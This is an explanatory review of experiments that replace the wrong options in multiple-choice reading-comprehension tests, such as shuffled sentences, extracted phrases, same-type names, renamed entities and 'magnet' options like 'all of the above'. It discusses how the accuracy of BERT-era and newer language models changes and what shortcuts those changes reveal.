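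| Distractors | MCTest (160 stories) | MCTest (500 stories) | RACE (middle school) | RACE (high school) | MCScript | MCScript2.0 | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.7 | 69.3 | 75.6 | 64.7 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 62.8 |
| Key appended | 47.9 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 43.6 | 79.2 | 69.6 | 47.9 |
| Key appended, shuffled | 73.5 | 66.2 | 65.1 | 50.0 | 75.4 | 65.4 | 76.1 |
| Shuffled key alone | 68.8 | 63.6 | 49.1 | 44.1 | 55.6 | 52.1 | 41.2 |

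A distractor made by shuffling the words of the correct answer differs from it only in word order. BERT could mostly tell the two apart on MCTest but could hardly do so on MCScript, where it scored 55.6%. Some of these items may be faulty, because shuffling a one-word answer, such as "Nils", produces an identical distractor.

BERT's accuracy on DREAM rose from 62.8% to 76.1% when the researchers appended the correct answer to each distractor and shuffled the result, so it corrected at least a third of its original errors. The swap probably helped because teachers had written the original distractors to be tempting, and shuffling turned them into nonsense.

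Nonsense alone doesn't explain the gain, since BERT scored only 41.2% against shuffled copies of the key. The words of the original distractor again mattered. BERT could use them to reject the option, while shuffling removed the readable statement that had led BERT to choose it.

### Length as another explanation

Adding a sentence to each distractor makes the correct answer the shortest option in almost every question. If BERT had learned that longer answers are more often right, it would choose a distractor even without matching words to the passage.

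Si and colleagues' figures don't rule out length as the main cause of the fall in accuracy, although they rejected that explanation. They compared the change in accuracy with the change in option length after appending and shuffling a sentence. The correlation was −0.64 on MCScript and −0.40 on middle school RACE. They described the results as showing no correlation, although −0.64 is fairly strong. If a fall in accuracy counts as a negative change, as the labels on their plots suggest, accuracy fell more where the options grew more.

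They also calculated the score of a program that always picks the longest option. The table compares that program's advantage over guessing with the accuracy BERT lost when they appended a readable sentence.

| Dataset | Longest option: points above chance | BERT: points lost |
|---|---|---|
| MCTest (500 stories) | 10.0 | 50.2 |
| MCTest (160 stories) | 9.6 | 57.2 |
| MCScript2.0 | 8.7 | 49.5 |
| MCScript | 5.0 | 49.1 |
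| RACE (high school) | 4.2 | 15.1 |
| RACE (middle school) | 4.1 | 15.6 |
| DREAM | 1.0 | 27.6 |

Except on DREAM, BERT's score fell more on the datasets where long answers were more often right. Answer length could well have contributed to the drop, but seven datasets are too few to be sure, especially as they also differ in size and number of options.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. On MCTest and DREAM, the readable and shuffled versions of a lengthened distractor have the same length, yet accuracy differed by at least 24 points. For RACE and MCScript, the best evidence comes from a test in which Si and colleagues shuffled the question and its distractors together and added the result to the end of the passage, leaving the options unchanged. This made the distractors match the passage better without making them longer, and accuracy still fell to 41.0% on middle school RACE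 and 36.2% on MCScript.

The researchers also followed one MCScript2.0 item word by word. The question is when someone brought a total of $38.25, the correct answer is "when pizza delivered", and the original distractor is "at the counter". The random sentence from the passage is "Then, I found a number to call." The researchers started with an empty distractor, added the sentence's shuffled words one at a time, and recorded the probability that BERT gave the distractor.

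| Distractor so far | Probability |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.107 |
| Six words and punctuation marks, ending in "a" | 0.206 |
| + number | 0.542 |
| + counter | 0.417 |
| + at | 0.504 |
| + found | 0.735 |
| + to | 0.784 |
| + call | 0.901 |

The first six additions together raised the probability by 0.10, "number" alone raised it by 0.34, and "counter", from the original distractor, lowered it. If only length mattered, each addition would have raised it by a similar amount. The passage words "number", "found" and "call" account for 86% of the total rise. Si and colleagues suggest that "number" had a large effect because it matches the figure in the question. This is only one item, though, and a word's effect may depend on when it is added. Si and colleagues could have separated length from matching across a whole test by appending equally long sentences from other passages.

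### Extracting phrases that resemble answers

A random sentence from the passage often has nothing to do with the question. In a later paper, Si and different co-authors looked for phrases in the passage that were plausible answers. They called the method distractor extraction and used it in AdvRACE, a benchmark with four altered versions of the 4,934-question RACE test.

The method uses a span extractor, a model that answers a question by marking a stretch of the passage. It gives each word one score as a possible start of the answer and another as a possible end. A span from word i to word j then scores start(i) + end(j). Training such a model requires passages that contain the answers word for word, which RACE passages don't. Si and colleagues solved this problem as follows:

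1. They inserted the key of each training question into its passage and trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, to find it.
2. They ran the trained extractor on the test passages without inserting anything. The extractor still ranked the spans, although none was the exact key.
3. From the 20 highest-ranked spans, they chose three that shared few words with the key or with one another.

An inserted answer may fit badly with the sentences around it. The extractor could then learn to pick text that seems out of place rather than text that answers the question.

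In one example, a boy called Everett talks to a town councillor, Mr. Hanson, about the land around a closed school. The item is an incomplete sentence, "Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to", and the correct answer is "provide money for a skateboard park".

| Original distractors | Extracted from the passage | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| beautify the neighbourhood | build the ramps | help the town councilor |
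| build an art centre for children | provide | help design and build the ramps |
| cut the area of the parking lot | repair the fence, it will be a great place for a skateboard park | buy the old school |

Only "build the ramps" is a normal answer. "Provide" lacks an object and is also the first word of the key. The longest option starts in the middle of one clause and runs through the next, so it doesn't complete the sentence grammatically. It also contains "for a skateboard park", four of the key's six words.

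A filter for shared words could miss this. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in the two texts combined. The long option and the key share 4 of 14 words, a similarity of only 0.29, because the option has so many other words. The option "provide" shares 1 of 6 words with the key, a similarity of 0.17, even though the key contains the whole option.

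For comparison, Si and colleagues trained UniLM, a language model that can generate text, to write distractors, using RACE questions and their original distractors. For each question, they chose three of its 50 best candidates that differed sufficiently from one another. They then tested four encoder models fine-tuned only on the original RACE items. The relative drop from the original accuracy is in brackets.

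| Model | Original | Extracted distractors | Model-written distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.5% | 32.9% (−52.0%) | 56.3% (−17.8%) |
| RoBERTa | 83.7% | 48.8% (−41.7%) | 68.9% (−17.7%) |
| XLNet | 79.9% | 44.0% (−44.9%) | 64.7% (−19.0%) |
| ALBERT | 86.0% | 52.0% (−39.5%) | 70.9% (−17.6%) |

Extracted distractors lowered accuracy by 44.5% on average, compared with 18.0% for model-written ones. Si and colleagues point out that models with higher original scores generally had smaller relative drops. But all four models lost nearly the same number of percentage points, between 34.0 and 35.9, so the relative drops were smaller mainly because the starting scores were higher.

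ALBERT's score fell the least, even though the extractor was a version of ALBERT, so the method wasn't just finding phrases that one particular model tends to choose. Length is also unlikely to explain the drops, since the average option grew only from 6.3 to 6.8 words. Some options did differ greatly in length, such as "provide" alongside a 13-word option.

### How far text matching explains the drop

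Si and colleagues think extraction probably worked better than generation because the models rely heavily on text matching. The earlier BERT results support this explanation. But copying is not the only difference between the two kinds of distractor, because the extractor learned to find right answers while UniLM learned to write wrong ones. The extracted phrases may be more tempting because they are closer to the truth.

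Some of their further examples suggest exactly this:

| Question | Key | Phrase from the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Alex arrive home in tears? | he failed in the Chinese exam | "zeroes" on his Chinese spelling test |
| What did the author's father advise him to do? | earn money to get what he wants | work |
| What can patients with rare diseases do by using social networking? | get emotional comfort | find other people online |

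Alex cried because of the zeroes on his spelling test, so the phrase means much the same as the key. The other two phrases are also defensible, because the father recommended having a job and the passage describes patients finding others with the same condition online.

The filter is partly responsible. It rejects phrases that share many words with the key, but when the key is a paraphrase, the supporting text in the passage may share few words with it. That text can rank highly because it answers the question and pass the filter because its wording differs. A model that picks it may have read the passage rather than just matched words. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since annotators judged 98% of a sample of 50 questions valid.

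The distractors that mislead people can also differ from those that mislead models. In an experiment in *Generating Distractors for Reading Comprehension Questions from Real Examinations* (2018), three annotators chose among four distractors, one from the original exam and one from each of three models, without knowing that the correct answer was missing. Across 540 questions, they chose the exam's distractor most often. UniLM was not among those three models, but its distractors misled the encoder models more than the original ones did. A larger drop in model accuracy therefore doesn't mean that a distractor would work better in an exam.

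The best way to isolate the effect of copying would be to paraphrase each extracted phrase, keeping its meaning and approximate length. If accuracy recovered, that would mean the exact wording had misled the model; otherwise, the idea itself was tempting or the phrase was a second right answer.

### Newer language models

BERT and the other encoder models in these experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since even the small Qwen3-8B outscores them on the unaltered RACE test. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested newer models like Qwen3-8B on wrong options that contain text copied from the passage, but related experiments show that exact wording still affects these models.

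Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe the most direct mechanism in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They gave GPT-2 XL and four Llama models a short context followed by an incomplete factual statement. Any word that appeared in the context became more probable as the next word, even a random one such as "Promotion". These words usually started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context could multiply that probability by 10 to 100. A false sentence such as "Japan is in Africa" had a stronger effect than a true one.

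The researchers traced the effect to between 3 and 10% of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Switching these heads off largely removed the effect.

If the experimenter scores each option separately, words from the passage should raise the score of a copied distractor. When the model instead answers with only a letter from a list, the copied words give that option no direct advantage, though they might still help it indirectly.

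Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, studied a choice much like the one between a paraphrased key and a copied distractor. They took a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence with similar words but a different meaning. For "She missed her connection in Gothenburg", these could be "In Gothenburg, she failed to catch her second train" and "She made her connection in Gothenburg". They then measured the distances d between the models' internal representations of the sentences. A model passed if

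d(sentence, paraphrase) < min[d(sentence, similar wording), d(paraphrase, similar wording)]

Shared words caused errors at every depth of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, though fewer in the later layers. Models trained to compare meanings did almost perfectly when only a name or other entity changed, but struggled when the change was to an attribute, such as a colour, or to a relation, such as who did what to whom. These results measure the models' representations rather than their answers, and a model may still answer correctly when its representations of two sentences are too close together.

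The evidence from models' answers is mixed. *NoLiMa* (2025), a benchmark for finding information in long texts, reports that models do much better when the question shares words with the relevant passage, but that accuracy falls severely when the shared words are in a misleading part of the text instead. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), however, reports that fixed kinds of distracting text often reduce the performance of advanced models such as GPT-4o by less than 5%. Both papers add the distraction to the text or prompt, not to the answer options.

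Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding*, tested wrong options using questions from English exams such as the GRE and TOEFL. They gave models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 a wrong option with a rationale and asked whether to accept it. The models did notably worse than in ordinary problem solving, especially when the option was partly true. However, an invented rationale makes an option more persuasive, and the overall scores don't separate options that copy wording from the passage from other kinds.

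Exact wording can also help. In another experiment, when they told models to copy out relevant text before interpreting it, accuracy on GRE reading questions rose from 87.1% to 90.4% for GPT-5 and from 69.3% to 84.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Looking for matching text is a sensible first step, but it becomes a shortcut when the model doesn't then check whether the text answers the question.

Results with scrambled text are also harder to interpret for newer models. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) reports that shuffling the words of the facts needed to answer a question barely affected language models. BERT gave similar results after training on shuffled passages, but a capable model may be able to restore the original order internally. Such a model would probably also recognise a scrambled distractor as nonsense, so readable phrases from the passage would be a better test of word matching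 today.

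## Using names, places and dates of the same type

Answers taken from the same passage are often the wrong type for the question, such as a person's name for a "where" question. A type-matched swap avoids this by using distractors of the same type as the correct answer, such as other places, people, dates or numbers.

The table compares four possible distractors for "Where did Mara miss her connection?", whose key is Gothenburg.

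| Distractor | Is it a place? | Is it in the passage? | What is enough to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils | No | Yes | The word "where" |
| Malmö | Yes | No | A search of the passage for the name |
| Lund | Yes | Yes | Knowing that Mara comes from Lund |
| Oslo | Yes | Yes | Knowing that Mara was travelling to Oslo |

Lund and Oslo are the harder distractors because the reader has to connect each place with the right fact.

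### How to build the swap

1. Label the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers in the passage. A named-entity recogniser, a program that finds such expressions and gives each a type, can do this automatically.
2. Find the type of the key, as narrowly as the question requires. For Gothenburg, "city" is better than "place".
3. Draw other entities of that type from the passage. If there are too few, take the rest from an outside list.
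4. Remove other names for the key and anything else that answers the question.

The passage about Mara mentions only two other cities, so the third distractor must come from outside it. Step 4 removes "Göteborg" because it is the Swedish name for Gothenburg, and "Sweden" because it is also a correct answer to where Mara missed her connection.

A database of facts can help with step 4. Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, used one to build WikiHop, a set of questions about linked Wikipedia articles. One question asks for the country of the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, and the options include India, Iran, Pakistan and Somalia. To find options of the right type, they took entities that answer the same kind of question about something else, and excluded any that the database listed as another correct answer. This guarantees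 a single right answer only if the database is complete, which they had to assume.

### How much the type gives away

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, gave a neural network the passage and the options but only the first word of each question. That word is often "who", "when" or "where", which reveals little more than the type of answer. The network scored 36.4% on RACE, compared with 42.7% with the whole question and 25% by chance. On MCScript it scored 70.9%, compared with 75.5% with the whole question and 50% by chance.

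However, these scores don't show that the network used type to choose its answers. Sugawara and colleagues point out that the wrong options in such tests usually have a suitable type already. They suspect the network did well because the wrong options appeared less often in the passage than the right one.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, provide better evidence. They turned HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph, into a multiple-choice test. For each question they drew nine distractors at random from the entities in the paragraphs, without matching their type to the answer. A small network given only the question and the ten options scored 68.0%, against a chance level of 10%. Two networks that were also given the paragraphs scored 68.8% and 70.0%, so, as with same-passage answers,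 the paragraphs added little.

The question-and-options network also scored 59.7% on WikiHop, even though the candidates were meant to be of the same type. In an example from Chen and Durrett, the question is about someone's employer, and only one candidate is an organisation that could employ the person. The rule for choosing candidates was evidently too loose in that case. The network may also have learned which names tend to be right. Welbl and colleagues had found that the United States was the answer to most country questions in their source data, so they left out articles about it and limited any single answer to 0.1% of the dataset.

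### Tests whose options are all names from the passage

Two older datasets used options of the same type from the start. They show which cues remain when the types match, but not how a swap changes accuracy, because neither has an earlier version with different wrong options.

*The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Children's Book Test. Each item has 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, followed by a 21st sentence with a word missing. The reader chooses the missing word from ten options. The nine wrong options are random words from the text that are the same type as the missing word (name, common noun, verb or preposition).

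The table gives accuracy in percent. The LSTM is a language model of that period, and the memory network stores short stretches of text around each candidate word.

| Reader | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, last sentence only | 52.0 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 67.6 |
| People, all sentences | 81.6 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 70.8 |
| LSTM, last sentence only | 40.8 | 54.1 | 81.3 | 80.2 |
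| LSTM, all sentences | 41.8 | 56.0 | 81.8 | 79.1 |
| Memory network, all sentences | 66.6 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |

Seeing the earlier sentences raised people's accuracy by almost 30 points when the missing word was a name, but by only 3 points when it was a preposition. Names of the same type are therefore good distractors for a reading test, because readers can rarely tell which name is right from the sentence around the gap alone. When the missing word was a name, the earlier sentences raised the LSTM's accuracy by only one point, which suggests that it hardly used them.

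People who saw only the last sentence chose the right name 52% of the time, far above the 10% expected by chance. One reason may be that many texts have fewer than ten names, so common nouns fill the remaining options. In one item, the sentence is "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little", and the options are Baxter, Cropper, Esther and seven words such as "fingers" and "spite". Only Baxter and Cropper fit after "Mr."

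Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) built *Who did What*, a set of more than 200,000 questions, from news articles. They made each question by removing a person's name from the first sentence of one article, and used a different article about the same events as the passage. The options are the people named in the passage, except those already named in the question. Each question has two to five options, and random guessing scores 32%.

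In one example, the question is which player Tottenham's manager may let leave. The options are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov, who both play for the club and scored in the match the passage describes. The reader has to notice that the transfer rumours concern Berbatov.

If both "Obama" and "Barack Obama" were options, Onishi and colleagues dropped the shorter one. If the missing name was "Clinton" and the passage mentioned both Bill and Hillary Clinton, they discarded the question.

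Matching the type did not remove every shortcut. Before any filtering, a program that always chose the person mentioned most often was right 61% of the time. The researchers therefore removed as few questions as possible to bring the scores of four simple programs close to chance.

| Rule for choosing a person | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| First person in the passage | 60% | 32% |
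| Most frequent person in the passage | 61% | 33% |
| Most probable name given the nearby words | 53% | 33% |
| Most common surname in news text | 43% | 32% |

The filter removed 49.9% of the questions. Someone who swaps options in an existing test could lose fewer questions by choosing names that occur about as often as the correct answer. In the passage about Mara, each city occurs once, so counting mentions doesn't reveal the answer.

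People answered 84 of 100 sampled questions correctly, while the best model scored 65%. Onishi and colleagues attribute most of the human errors to mistakes by the programs that recognised names and parsed sentences. Automatic labelling can therefore damage a considerable share of items, so someone should check the results by hand.

### Rules for names, dates and numbers

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adequate Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions*, describe a program that writes distractors for questions on reading passages from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It applies different rules to different types of answer:

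| Type of answer | How the program finds a distractor |
|---|---|
| Number or date | Changes the value by one or two units, or picks a random value, often from a small range around it. It treats "Friday" as 5, so it can turn it into "Thursday". |
| Person | Picks another person from the passage at random. If there is none, it uses an online thesaurus or a database of notable people. |
| Place or organisation | Looks in the passage first, then outside it for something closely related, such as Boston or Chicago for New York. |

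Human judges rated 303 distractors for 101 questions and decided that 96% could be ruled out only with some understanding of the passage. This figure also covers ordinary words, for which the program has separate rules. Zhang and colleagues did not give the finished questions to test-takers or models.

The rule for dates can produce a second right answer. One question asks when a company hopes to be harvesting metals from asteroids, and the correct answer is "by 2020". The wrong options include "by 2021" and "by 2030", but a company that has started by 2020 has also started by those later dates. Changing the date slightly in both directions also tends to put the correct answer in the middle of the range, which a test-taker could learn to exploit.

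### The evidence on type-matched swaps

No published experiment appears to have taken an existing reading test such as RACE, replaced only the wrong options with names, places or dates of the same type as the correct answer, and measured the change in accuracy. Si and colleagues tried six kinds of alteration for AdvRACE, but none involved selecting names by type.

Most work from 2025 and 2026 uses language models to write the distractors. *D-GEN* (2025) presents a model for this. The prompt in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) is simply a request for "good distractors" for a question and its answer. A model would probably suggest other cities for Gothenburg, but without the passage it couldn't identify Lund and Oslo as the useful ones.

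The closest controlled experiment changed paragraphs instead of options. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) also used HotpotQA, which gives the reader two relevant paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. They judged that 35% of one common kind of question was easy because the irrelevant paragraphs were weak. The main weakness was that few of them were about the right type of entity. For example, one question asks for the former name of an animal, but only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal.

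A BERT model that reads each paragraph separately had an F1 score of 67.1 with the original irrelevant paragraphs. Its score fell to 46.8 when these were replaced with the paragraphs it ranked as most likely to contain the answer, and to 40.7 when the replacements also had to match the relevant paragraphs in type. After training on paragraphs that misled the original model, BERT scored 58.4 on the type-matched version, so much of the drop came from the model's unfamiliarity with this kind of distractor.

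In a 2022 contest, teams wrote questions to make a model fail at marking the answer in a short passage. Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, noticed that the model nearly always gave an answer of the right type, even to nonsense questions. With a passage about the Texas colonist Stephen Austin, it gave his name when asked who won a 1997 Golden Globe for Best Actor.

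The team reports anecdotally that questions were harder for the model when the passage contained many entities of the type asked for. For example, a "who" question was harder with ten people in the passage than with one. They give no separate error rate for this effect. The model failed on 62% of their official questions, but these also used other tricks, such as arithmetic and confusing grammar.

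### Renaming an entity everywhere

Another test also replaces names, but it measures whether a model relies on what it already knows about them. Suppose an experimenter changes Gothenburg to the invented name "Tarvik" in both the passage and the key, leaving the story's structure and the correct option the same. A model that relies on its knowledge of Gothenburg may fail. However, if the other options are people, a model that relies on option type will still pass, because "Tarvik" is the only place.

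Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, replaced names in five datasets in which the model marks the answer in the passage. Their program found answers that were people, organisations or places, identified the part of each name to replace, and substituted a new name in the passage, question and answer. The new names came from other answers in the same test, databases of real names, or a generator of random letters.

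The table shows how often BERT's answer matched the correct one exactly, in percent.

| Names | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| From other answers in the test | 78.7 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 53.6 | 59.0 |
| From databases | 78.8 | 62.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Random letters | 76.9 | 59.0 | 49.5 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

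Renaming hurt performance far more on SearchQA and TriviaQA. Both datasets pair questions with web pages that were matched automatically because they contained the answer, whether or not they supported it. Yan and colleagues suggest that BERT therefore learned to rely on familiar names instead of the text.

On TriviaQA, renaming entities with names from databases lowered BERT's score by 36.3 points when the answer was a place, 19.0 when it was a person and 16.8 when it was an organisation. This matters for option swaps too, because a distractor from outside the passage may be more or less familiar to the model than the correct answer. A change in accuracy could then reflect familiarity as well as the distractor's type.

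Familiar names still affect current models. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, wrote multiple-choice questions about veiled insults in a Chinese palace drama. They consistently renamed the characters in 508 items but kept the dialogue and the relationships. Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy fell from 67.9% to an average of 58.2% over two sets of new names. Qwen3-8B fell from 36.2% to 32.5%, but a version trained on expert interpretations of the drama barely changed, from 63.4% to 64.1%. Some of Qwen3.8-Max's original score may have come from memory of the characters in its training data.

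### Where the method stops working

Type-matched swaps suit questions with short factual answers, such as "who", "where", "when" and "how many" questions, but most exam questions are not of this kind. In *Multiple Choice Question Corpus Analysis for Distractor Characterization*, Pho, André and colleagues (2014) labelled 484 distractors by hand and found that 365, or 75.4%, were not named entities. In tests of English comprehension the share was 78.7%. Of the other 119 distractors, 102 already had the same type as the correct answer. For those items, a swap would help mainly by replacing names from outside the passage with names from inside it.

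*Co-Attention Hierarchical Network* (2019) similarly points out that methods based on entities can supply only words or short phrases as distractors, while questions in real exams usually require the reader to summarise the text or infer something from it. There is no name to swap if the question is why Mara travelled to Oslo, what the author thinks of her or what the main idea of the passage is.

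Zhang and colleagues extend their method to longer answers by changing one word at a time. "Because her brother was ill" could become "Because her father was ill". This can reveal the key, however, as in one of their own examples:

| Key | Distractors |
|---|---|
| the cost of life | the cost of happiness; the cost of experience; the risk of life |

"Cost" occurs in three options and "life" in two, and only the key contains both. A test-taker could therefore find the key by choosing the option that most resembles the others, and the same method works on five of the eight examples in the paper.

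## Using options unrelated to the passage, and "none of the above"

The swaps described so far offer more tempting wrong answers, so a drop in accuracy may only mean that the items became harder. An option unrelated to the passage should make an item easier. If "To reduce the cost of computers" replaces "To attend a wedding" as a reason for Mara's journey, the reader has one less answer to consider. If a model's accuracy stays the same or falls after such a swap, harder items are unlikely to be the reason.

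Test makers often worry that unrelated options are too easy to rule out. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes turning open questions into multiple-choice ones by using answers to other questions as wrong options. The researchers suspected that a model could dismiss these options as irrelevant without knowing the right answer, so they also had a language model write more plausible ones.

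### Replacing every distractor

Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2019), in *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples*, replaced all three wrong options in each RACE test item with random options from other items. They expected people to find the right answer by elimination. On 500 of these items, people who saw the question and options but not the passage scored 86.4%.

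The researchers then tested five neural networks from before BERT, all trained on the original RACE items. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original distractors | Unrelated distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Gated Attention Reader | 44.08 | 43.60 |
| Stanford Attention Reader | 43.30 | 43.17 |
| Dynamic Co-attention Network | 41.75 | 41.00 |
| BiDAF | 41.75 | 41.02 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 41.97 | 37.86 |

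None of the networks improved. They were no better at rejecting options about an unrelated text than options a teacher had written for the question.

They still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they had learned something, possibly a cue in the options themselves, such as length or style. A network that relied only on such a cue would score about the same after this swap, because random options from other RACE items have the same general style as the ones they replace.

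Removing distractors instead of replacing them helped the networks little more than it would help someone guessing. The Gated Attention Reader scored 52.0% with one random distractor removed and 65.9% with two removed. Guessing would score 33.3% and 50%, so the model's lead over chance shrank from 19.1 points before any removal to 18.7 and then 15.9.

On a 500-item sample, Parikh and colleagues also removed the distractor that human annotators found most confusing. Four of the five networks did slightly worse than when a random distractor was removed, though the differences are small enough to be noise. The networks were apparently confused by different options than people were.

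Training may partly explain these results. It included only distractors written for each passage, so the networks never had to learn to reject unrelated ones. But a network that checked whether an option answered the question should still have rejected many of them.

### Magnet options

A carefully chosen unrelated option can mislead a model even when a random one may not. In *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Lin, Zou and Ding (2021) searched for unrelated options that models prefer to the right answer on many different questions, which they called magnet options.

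They fine-tuned two sizes each of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa on RACE. They collected all 8,372 options from 2,093 RACE questions and scored them against 346 test questions about other passages. This takes almost 2.9 million scores per model, but when options are scored separately, the original ones need scoring only once.

The interference score of an unrelated option k is the share of questions on which it outscores all the original options:

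T(k) = (1/N) × Σ T(i, k)

N is the number of questions. T(i, k) is 1 if option k scores higher than every original option of question i, and 0 otherwise. The table gives an example with invented scores for "All of the above".

| Question | Highest score among the original options | Score of "All of the above" | T(i, k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did Mara travel to Oslo? | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Where did Mara miss her connection? | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0 |
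| Who was ill? | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1 |
| What is Mara's job? | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1 |

The interference score is 3/4, or 0.75. Every unrelated option would score 0 with a perfect model and about 0.2 with a model that rated options at random, because the new option is one of five.

For 1,000 randomly chosen unrelated options, the average interference score was 0.06 to 0.07 in the smaller version of each model. Unlike the older networks that Parikh and colleagues tested, these models usually rejected an unrelated option. But a few options that combine others, such as "all the above", scored around 0.8. An ordinary sentence, "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie", reached 0.34.

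The models tended to prefer the same options. The correlation between their interference scores averaged about 0.76, so an option that attracts one model will probably attract another.

Lin and colleagues then replaced one distractor in each RACE test item with a magnet option. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original | With "A, B and C" | With the sentence about the film |
|---|---|---|---|
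| BERT-base | 61.4 | 9.4 | 38.1 |
| BERT-large | 68.1 | 16.7 | 52.4 |
| ALBERT-base | 68.3 | 21.7 | 33.4 |
| ALBERT-large | 75.2 | 6.4 | 50.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 73.8 | 16.6 | 65.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6 | 29.7 | 79.8 |

ALBERT-large lost 68.8 points. With separate scoring, that means it chose "A, B and C" on at least 68.8% of the items. RoBERTa-large must have chosen it on at least 54.9%, but it lost only 4.8 points to the sentence about the film. In all three families, the larger version lost fewer points to that sentence than the smaller one.

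The sentence about the film is true of almost any passage, because few passages are about films. The models may have favored it because nothing in the passage contradicts it, even though it answers none of the questions. Other magnets are cautious statements, such as "may meet with difficulties sometimes", or general morals, such as "one good turn deserves another". These may resemble right answers to questions about a passage's main idea or lesson.

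Some magnets could also be correct answers. For example, "Introduce the topic of the passage" is a reasonable answer to a question about the purpose of an opening paragraph. Lin and colleagues excluded options from the same passage and exact copies of the original options, but those exclusions wouldn't catch such a case. Correct magnets can't explain the largest drops, though, and the magnets did not mislead people in a small test. Further training on items that included magnet options eliminated most of the effect.

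### Why "all of the above" attracts models

A model that scores each option separately can't check whether A, B and C are right when it scores the option "A, B and C". It can at best estimate how often such an option is right, perhaps with some help from the passage and question.

If exam writers mostly include "all of the above" when it is the correct answer, a model would learn to give it a high score. The drop in accuracy would then come from relying on a pattern that held in training and from a limitation of scoring each option separately. It would be weak evidence of how well the model understood the passage.

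This explanation is an inference, because Lin and colleagues don't report how often such options are correct in RACE. It fits their finding that interference scores before and after fine-tuning were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.023 and −0.013. The models' preferences therefore came mainly from training on RACE, not from their earlier training on general text. But that comparison covered unrelated options of all kinds, so counting how often "all of the above" is the correct answer in the RACE training set would be a more direct test.

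Separate scoring can't be the whole explanation, because a model that sees all the options together can have the same preference. Ram and Qian (2024), in *A Study on the Vulnerability of Test Questions against ChatGPT-based Cheating*, gave ChatGPT questions from medical entrance exams. When "All of the above" was the last option but wrong, ChatGPT still chose it 81% of the time. The questions kept their original options, so the other options may have been unusually hard to reject.

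Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, added "All of the above" as a fifth option to questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Across 28 language models, scores with and without the extra option had a correlation of 0.990. The researchers conclude that the models are generally robust to the added option, but the correlation shows only that the models kept almost the same ranking. It would have been perfect even if every model had lost 20 points.

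### Unrelated options with and without the evidence

Newer models can do much better when the distractors are unrelated, but only if they have the evidence needed to answer. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used 175 medical questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without an image. Each had five options, so chance accuracy was 20%. They replaced one to four distractors with options from other questions in the same dataset, and tested models with and without the image.

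The table gives accuracy in percent with the original distractors and after replacing all four.

| Model | With image, original | With image, replaced | Without image, original | Without image, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 90.9 | 37.7 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 92.6 | 37.1 | 17.1 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 89.1 | 37.7 | 20.0 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 85.1 | 33.7 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 84.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

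GPT-4o scored so low without the image because it often refused to answer.

Neither score is enough by itself to show that GPT-5 used the image. The rise to 90.9% with the image might only mean that the new options didn't suit the questions. But GPT-5 scored just 20.0% on the same options without the image, so it couldn't find the answer from the question and options alone. It must have used the image to reject the new options.

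Without the image, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 20.0% when the distractors were replaced. The question and the correct answer stayed the same, so its earlier advantage must have come from something about the original distractors. GPT-5 may have recognised the full set of options from a published question, or used relationships between the diagnoses. Gu and colleagues also suspect memorised questions and learned associations.

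The swap also shows more clearly how much the image helps. The image raised GPT-5's score by 28.6 points with the original distractors and by 70.9 points with unrelated ones.

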